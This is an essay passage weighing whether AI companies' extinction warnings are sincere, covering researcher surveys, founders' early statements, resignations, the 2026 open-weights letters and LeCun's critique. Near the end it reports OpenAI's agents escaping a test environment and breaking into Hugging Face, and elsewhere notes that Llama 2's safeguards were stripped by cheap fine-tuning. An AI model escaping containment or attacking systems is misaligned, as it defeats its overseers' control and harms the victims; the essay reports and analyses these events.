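Alexander relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace's team ran the latest round in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

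The central question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was about 18%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. Across all three, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Most respondents (72%) wanted more safety research.

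Disempowerment is a broader category than extinction. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably but permanently under machine control could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, though people often describe it that way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected that the 2023 round's framing of the question promotes the idea of an existential threat.

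The 10% response rate could also bias the result, since worried people may be more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. Few people with so little interest in the subject would fill in a long survey to promote it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2024 invitation thought the risk was zero, about 760 published researchers would still put it at 10% or more.

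But Alexander is comparing company staff with everyone else, and the survey is not well suited to that comparison. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 median was at least 5% in both industry and academia, but one group could still have been much more concerned than the other. "Industry" also covers far more than the few companies at the frontier. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think it includes too few people from those companies, which now publish less at the venues used for the sample.

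The 2016 round is better evidence that people would worry about AI without prompting from the companies. AI Impacts found the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, in 2016 as in 2023. Marketing by OpenAI and Anthropic can't have produced the 2016 figure, because OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell, and Anthropic did not exist. Their marketing could have contributed to the later rise, though, because by December 2024 anyone working in AI had heard the companies' warnings many times.

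Researchers can also take extinction seriously without putting it first. Portfolio reports that 83% of the 2024 respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers described their worries in their own words. The team member who sorted most of the answers found that they were mainly about immediate, social problems, and 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts points out that 4% of the people invited to that survey took part. The two results are compatible in any case, because a researcher may find a 10% chance of catastrophe alarming when a pollster asks about it and still think about other problems most days.

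Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. When Grace's team asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Researchers therefore give considerable support to the companies' warning about danger, but much less to their proposal to slow down. They also forecast later dates than the companies do, with the median respondent expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2042.

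A quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or lower, and a quarter put it at 25% or higher. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. The disagreement is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure, but the subject still deserves attention because a 1% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other industry.

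Ignorance may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but people who already find the arguments plausible are also more likely to study them, so the pattern doesn't show that the arguments are right.

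Two newer surveys add less than their headlines suggest:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 risks, they saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if policy did not change. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone.
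- In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and the respondents had just lived through a month of headlines about extinction.

Alexander also cites the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI might destroy humanity, and their names come first on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, ahead of the heads of the companies. The third, Yann LeCun, is unworried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years.

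Some of the other voices that seem independent also have ties to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI Impacts. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

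Grace answers that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The ties matter more for nonprofits' reports and open letters than for the survey, because most of the researchers who answered it have no connection with this circle.

### What the founders said before they had companies

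Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in October 2013. Alexander found the 62-page transcript of a conversation between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of Yudkowsky's research institute. Yudkowsky had been warning for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. According to a 2025 profile by Big Technology, he was at Stanford after his doctorate, studying proteins in and around tumours. He moved into AI in November 2014, when he joined the Chinese search company Baidu.

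Amodei's own account, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is similar but puts the worry slightly later. He writes that he joined the field because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, soon saw that it also carried serious risks, and was working on those risks by 2016. He is referring to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with Christiano and four others. The paper discusses how a cleaning robot might knock over a vase, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one, and says that nobody needs extreme scenarios to take such accidents seriously.

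By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no products, and his proposals looked much like his current ones. He said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them entered the field. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Alexander takes this episode from a New Yorker article, in which Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

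Other founders also gave warnings before they started their companies. Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, by urging people to prepare for superintelligent machines in order to avert disaster. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

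These statements are strong evidence against the idea that the founders invented the danger to sell shares, but weaker evidence about imminence. Amodei worried in 2013 that superintelligence could be catastrophic, which is not the same as predicting that it would arrive in the 2020s. The date matters a great deal to an investor deciding what Anthropic is worth today, and the early record contains little evidence about it.

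Altman's case is also less clear-cut than Amodei's. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI grew out of that exchange. His warning came only shortly before the company and became the reason for founding it.

The founders' sincerity is weak evidence that they are right, because founding an AGI company selects for people who already believe in AGI. If 30 of 1,000 talented researchers in 2015 were convinced that AGI was coming and would change everything, those 30 would be the most likely to leave good jobs to build it. A reporter who visited their companies ten years later would find sincere believers in every office, whether or not the 30 had been right.

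Investors then select among founders a second time. If they prefer founders who describe the technology as world-changing, those who sincerely hold the most dramatic beliefs will raise more money, build larger companies and be interviewed more often than equally sincere founders with modest beliefs. Commercial pressure can therefore shape what the public hears without anyone lying or exaggerating.

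Belief and interest can also strengthen each other within one person. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works better for the leading company. If he is right, Anthropic's commercial success makes the world safer, and he has a moral reason to want what its shareholders want. He acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

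He believes that AI is very dangerous, as do many researchers with nothing to gain. He also believes that Anthropic should be among the companies building it, because otherwise less careful people would lead. Nothing in Grace's survey supports this second belief, which is much more convenient for him than the first.

### People who gave up jobs or equity

Someone who resigns over the danger has less to gain from warning about it than someone who stays. Alexander cites several such people and says there are dozens more.

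Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He was 75 and gave his age as another reason for leaving, so he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He has continued to warn about AI since. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that when the BBC asked him about a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade, he said it didn't seem unreasonable.

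Kokotajlo took a bigger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He refused, though he couldn't have known that OpenAI would abandon the threat after the news site Vox exposed it.

Jacob Coxon also probably gave up millions of dollars when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, with the company about to go public. Besides objecting to the danger, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down how powerful their systems would become, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His accusation is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies exaggerate their models' abilities to impress investors.

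Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. He had once estimated the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at about 50%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano understands the technology well, having helped to invent the training of AI on human feedback, but his old friendship with Amodei makes him a less independent witness than Hinton.

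Resignations are good evidence that the warnings are sincere but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the most alarmed employees are the most likely to resign publicly, while those who leave because they are bored or unconvinced rarely announce it. A few dozen departures from companies that employ thousands could mean that alarm is widespread or that only a minority shares it.

The same difficulty affects a set of video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published after Coxon's resignation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had so far released twelve, with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss.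 Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

Still, these people make it hard to believe that company executives are lying about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. If executives had invented the danger to sell shares, they would have had to fool their own safety researchers, who know the models better than almost anyone and include people willing to give up a fortune.

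### Whether a plot would make sense

Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be foolish, partly because the companies had other options. A company that wanted rules to shut out competitors could cite Chinese espionage or consumer privacy without making its customers wonder whether the product they pay for could cause human extinction. The warnings have also brought the companies political trouble.

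The behaviour of other technology companies supports him. If talk of extinction were good for business, everyone who profits from AI would be tempted to use it. Apart from Musk, the heads of the big technology companies have mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has made more money from the AI boom than any other, told The New Yorker the same year that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical".

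A critic could answer that those companies already had large profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in an extraordinary future. But Altman's warnings became less alarming as OpenAI's need for money grew. In 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. In 2017 Brockman had to ask how a plan to prevent a catastrophic arms race would help OpenAI raise money, which suggests that the commercial value of such plans was not obvious to the people accused of exploiting it.

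This argument works better against the idea of a conspiracy than against the critics. Michael Serazio, the media scholar, holds that a warning can work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it to, and Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, so neither critic's case depends on a plot. A company can happen upon a message that attracts investors, notice that it does no harm, and keep using it. Companies also sometimes pursue foolish strategies for years, so the fact that a plan would be unwise is only moderate evidence that nobody adopted it.

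### A real danger and a misleading response

Kokotajlo doesn't fit on either side of this argument. He complains that the companies' talk weakens the political will to act, but he is more worried about AI than almost anyone who works at them. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. In his Palisade interview, Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

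A warning could have that effect in a fairly ordinary way. Suppose a senator reads that AI might end the world and wants to stop the companies building it. The head of one of them then agrees that the situation is grave, invites evaluators in and proposes talks with China. The senator now has a responsible partner and a process to follow, so a ban begins to look hasty, and the company goes on training models.

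Kokotajlo doesn't think this requires bad faith. He says in Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and believe things would be worse if they stopped. In the same article, Irving complains that the companies present the race as a coordination problem when any of them could stop on its own. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

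It is hard to measure whether the companies' talk has weakened the will to regulate, since nobody knows what Congress would have done if the companies had kept quiet. Anthropic's draft bill, which is weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, fits Kokotajlo's account. Amodei's November essay fits it less well, because in it he calls for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic lobbies hard for a binding law of that kind, Kokotajlo will find it hard to argue that its warnings are a substitute for one.

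## The case for open models, and the interests of those who make it

People who defend open-weight models are mostly worried that a few companies will control AI. They are less worried that it will escape everyone's control, which is the danger Kokotajlo and Amodei describe. On this view, the leading labs' warnings can do harm even when they are sincere, because a frightened government might hand the technology to those labs.

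The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban such models. A White House official dismissed the reports as "baseless speculation", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, but two groups of companies still wrote letters.

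### The letters of July 2026

The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for start-ups with nearly 200 members, wrote to the administration on July 22. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes the letter in most detail. The association argued that cutting off access to foreign model weights would stifle competition, entrench the largest companies and act as a tax on intelligence. It wanted American developers to stay free to publish weights unless the government could show that publication itself created a material risk and that no narrower safeguard would be enough. It accepted stricter requirements for models controlled by companies from hostile countries, but only in government systems and critical infrastructure. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, said a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. "It's great for Anthropic," he added, in The Next Web's *A Chinese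 model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026).

The second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on July 24, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. The list of signatories kept growing, so reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the launch version, lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A day later, IT之家's *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026) counted 35, including OpenAI. Google joined the same weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the same text, lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not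 Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it changed its mind. Two days before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two labs as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Signing also required little of OpenAI, since the letter commits nobody to releasing anything, and TechRadar called it vague enough to read in several ways. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may simply not want the government deciding which models a company can offer.

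### What openness is supposed to achieve

The letter mainly argues that open models spread power more widely. A start-up, university or hospital can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Many companies can compete to host and adapt the same model, and its developer cannot decide who uses it or for what.

Yann LeCun has made a broader version of this argument for years. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and if a handful of companies built them all, those companies would largely decide what the world reads. He therefore wants many different assistants, just as a democracy needs many newspapers. He thinks only open models that people everywhere can adapt will serve every language and culture. In 2023, when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, he was replying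 to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about AI's dangers. LeCun warned that if such campaigns succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. He doubts that today's methods lead to AGI, but the argument doesn't require that doubt, because control of AI matters more as AI becomes more capable.

Open weights also make users less dependent on their supplier. In June 2026 the US government's export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Companies that had built products on them had to wait, but a downloaded model running on a company's own machines would have kept working. The Little Tech Association adds that a rural hospital which hosts its own model can keep its patients' records in the building. It says that in a survey of founders linked to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, almost half of the companies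 that replied ran most of their operations on open-weight models.

The signatories also argue that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure", because they can be breached or go wrong in ways that outsiders can't detect. The break-in at Hugging Face that July supports this argument in two ways. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, and when Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, the guardrails didn't distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", its head of machine learning says in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

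This is the best evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need open models, though it comes from Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models and which signed the letter at launch. But GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, and it would not have refused an attacker either. A developer of closed models could have solved Hugging Face's problem by exempting verified defenders from its guardrails.

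Open weights are also valuable to researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". With the weights, a researcher can look at what happens inside a model and retrain it to see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas the developer of a closed model can alter or retire it at any time.

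The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where public scrutiny has made programs safer. The comparison holds for finding faults but is much weaker for fixing them. When someone finds a security flaw in the Linux operating system, its maintainers write a patch and most computers running Linux install it. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, and although its developer can train a better version, anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it.

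### Weights that nobody can recall

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that a ban that applied to American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed about safety, because developers can't easily put guardrails on an open model or monitor its use, and can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

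Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. In 2023 researchers at Palisade removed them from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. A little more training on examples of compliance is enough to undo the refusals.

How much this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and the answer probably differs by field. In computer security, a defender with a capable model can find and patch a hole within days. Amodei worries more about biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter uses cybersecurity as its main example of why defenders need open access, and its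 reasoning may be sound there but still fail for biology.

Defenders of openness can point to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. This was a good objection to the alarm about the models of 2023, many of which gave an attacker little information beyond what a library holds, but it becomes weaker as open models gain abilities that no library can provide.

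A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data before training a set of models. The filtered models were otherwise about as capable as unfiltered ones, and they resisted attempts to put the knowledge back through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Amodei himself mentions promising research on making open models safer, some of it by Anthropic.

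Closed weights could also be stolen. A thief could remove a closed model's safeguards as easily as an open model's, and the public would have had no time to prepare. This is a reason to guard closed models better, but it hardly supports publishing dangerous ones, since a theft might never happen.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and the Little Tech Association would make the government prove the risk before it could stop a release. The two sides disagree mainly about who has to prove what, and when. Amodei has the better argument for the most capable models. A company that releases a closed model too early can restrict it the next day, but by the time an open model has caused a demonstrated harm, nobody can take it back. His argument applies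 much less to the models most start-ups use, and he would exempt less capable models entirely.

### Why a chip maker wants models to be cheap

Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too, and an old idea about pricing explains many of them. Two products are complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky based his advice to companies on this in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products’ complements." A product becomes a commodity when many companies sell interchangeable versions of it and competition pushes its price down towards its cost. *Laws of Tech* quotes Spolsky's example of the personal computer. Once many manufacturers were making near-identical PCs, prices fell and sales rose, which increased demand for the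 Microsoft operating system that PC owners needed.

Models and computing power are complements as well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an insurer pays $1 million a year for a closed model to read its claims. Computing accounts for $400,000 of that, and the rest covers the developer's research and profit. Then someone releases an open model that does the job equally well. Several cloud companies offer it, and competition brings the price down to about $400,000, saving the insurer about $600,000. The lower price also makes AI worth using for other work, such as answering routine letters. If the insurer spends all its savings that way, the sellers of computing receive $1 million instead of $400,000.

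If the insurer keeps the savings, the sellers of computing gain nothing. The strategy works only if lower prices lead people to use much more AI. Huang thinks cheaper models will widen the use of AI and raise demand for chips, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026).

Nvidia has another reason to want open models. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, are trying to depend on Nvidia less, partly by building their own chips. Companies that sell models want cheap chips, just as Nvidia wants cheap models. Orders from businesses that run open models could replace some of those Nvidia would lose. But Nvidia has also invested in both labs, and if open models took away the labs' revenue, they would buy fewer chips. So Huang is betting that open models will increase overall demand for computing.

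Microsoft's interests conflict more sharply. It rents out the servers on which customers run open models, and it puts AI into its office software, where the model is a cost, so cheap models help both businesses. But it also has a stake in OpenAI, which could lose value if open models hurt that company. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter. Because of that stake, Microsoft's support is better evidence that it believes the letter's argument than Nvidia's support is. However, Microsoft also has reason to want alternatives to OpenAI, a supplier it no longer controls access to.

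Models are mainly something that Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups have to buy. One of these start-ups, Replit, sells AI tools for writing software. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release open models. All three companies signed the letter at launch, as did Meta, where Marc Andreessen has long been a director, so the 25 original signatories were not all independent of one another.

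Some supporters of open models have less to gain financially. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit partly funded by software companies, argued against restrictions in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Academics such as Venkatasubramanian want models they can study. Concentration could also still be harmful even though Nvidia profits from open models, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic and the dangers of AI.

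### Meta's change of course

Meta is a good case for testing whether a company's arguments follow its commercial interest, because its commercial position changed while its chief executive's arguments were on record. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a long defence of open release, which he called necessary for a positive AI future. He also acknowledged that it suited Meta's business. Meta earned its money from advertising and didn't sell access to models, so giving them away "doesn't undercut" its revenue, Entrepreneur reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Zuckerberg resented Apple's control over what Meta could build for the iPhone, and did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way.

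A year later Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", given the risks of superintelligence. Meta was then spending heavily on a new laboratory. It had given earlier models away, but the laboratory's Muse Spark model, released in 2026, was closed, so Meta could sell access to it. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta would offer the model to selected partners through an API.

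Meta then returned to releasing open models. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

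Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the new licence requires any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Meta's restriction applies to the cloud companies best placed to undercut its own paid service, while leaving smaller developers free to spread the model.

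Zuckerberg's defenders can say that he never promised to release everything. In April 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible. But safety explains Meta's decision to withhold a model in 2026 better than its decision to open a newer one within months. Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*.

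Meta's competitive position explains both moves. A company with a leading model can charge for access, while one that is behind loses less by giving its model away and gains more when developers adopt it. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg may well believe what he writes about concentrated power, but so far Meta has not kept its models open when it had something to sell.

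### Free weights on rented computers

Some critics of the big AI companies think openness does much less to spread power than its supporters claim. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Signal's Meredith Whittaker argue this in *Why ‘Open’ AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They agree that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But building and running a large model takes data, labour, software tools and enormous computing power, and a few companies dominate their supply. Openness can even strengthen those companies. When outside developers improve a model or tool that Meta has released, Meta can use the improvements in its own products without paying for them.

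Developers can get the weights of Muse Spark Open, for example, from sources that include the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which earn money when customers run the model there. The July letter nearly concedes the problem by asking the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, but it does not ask the cloud companies among its authors to charge less for computing.

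Supporters of openness can answer that using a model takes far less computing than training one. According to Mint, two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run Muse Spark Open. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 816 gigabytes, so they just fit. Smaller hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI also offer the model, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. This competition supports the claim that open weights make users less dependent on any one supplier.

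Releasing a model openly does not give users any say over which models get built. A start-up can run Muse Spark Open but could not have trained it, and Meta decides whether it will have a successor. The strongest evidence against the broader claim in Widder et al. is that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, built models close to the frontier without belonging to the large American technology companies.

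The companies that publish open weights are also few, and they could stop for the same reasons Meta did. Users would keep the copies they had, but those would fall further behind with each new closed model.

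## The case that language models are not close to general intelligence

Some critics think the warnings are wrong even if everyone who gives them is sincere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus grants that most people who warned of imminent AGI meant well, but he thinks they gave the companies free publicity for something the technology can't deliver.

Yann LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text can't understand the physical world or plan. Gary Marcus argues that language models reason unreliably and fail on unfamiliar problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly, because institutions take years to adopt it.

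A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and AI's recent success in mathematics affects each differently. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the conjecture as having "totemic significance" in the AI world.

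### LeCun on text and the physical world

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and its weights are adjusted to make the correct token more likely. LeCun thinks this works because text is made from a limited set of separate symbols, so the model can assign a probability to each one. But nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable.

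According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, LeCun concludes that language models can't predict the consequences of an action, as a pedestrian does before crossing a road. He also concludes that they can't plan by comparing the consequences of different actions. A model can write out a plan, but he thinks it is only choosing text that sounds like a good one. For example, when someone asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too.

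LeCun also compares the amount of text available for training with the visual data a young child receives, as 杨 (2026) reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or up to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which makes about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

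The number of bytes a child sees is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because each second of sight mostly repeats the one before. Children born blind miss all of this data and still learn to reason and plan, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters. They do explore the world by touch and movement, so LeCun could still be right that intelligence needs physical experience. Leading companies also train their models on images and video. LeCun replies that generating the next frame is the wrong way to learn from video, because so much of it is noise.

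He wants to build "world models" instead, which would predict how a situation changes when someone acts on it. His design predicts an abstract description of the future and leaves out the details, much as someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but not which way. In March 2026 researchers published a small model of this kind that succeeded 96% of the time at simple control tasks such as pushing a block into position. That result is promising for robotics but far from general intelligence.

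Some of LeCun's claims about language models have already failed. In talks in 2023 he argued that their errors build up, so that if a model has probability *e* of going wrong at each token and can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But models can notice and correct mistakes, especially when other software checks their work. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code long, which would be practically impossible if errors built up as the formula assumes.

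In February 2026 LeCun told a summit in Delhi that AI agents "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" and that language models can't make such predictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Five months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He may be right about the cause, but agents that can carry out such a break-in must be able to anticipate the effects of their actions somehow, at least on computers.

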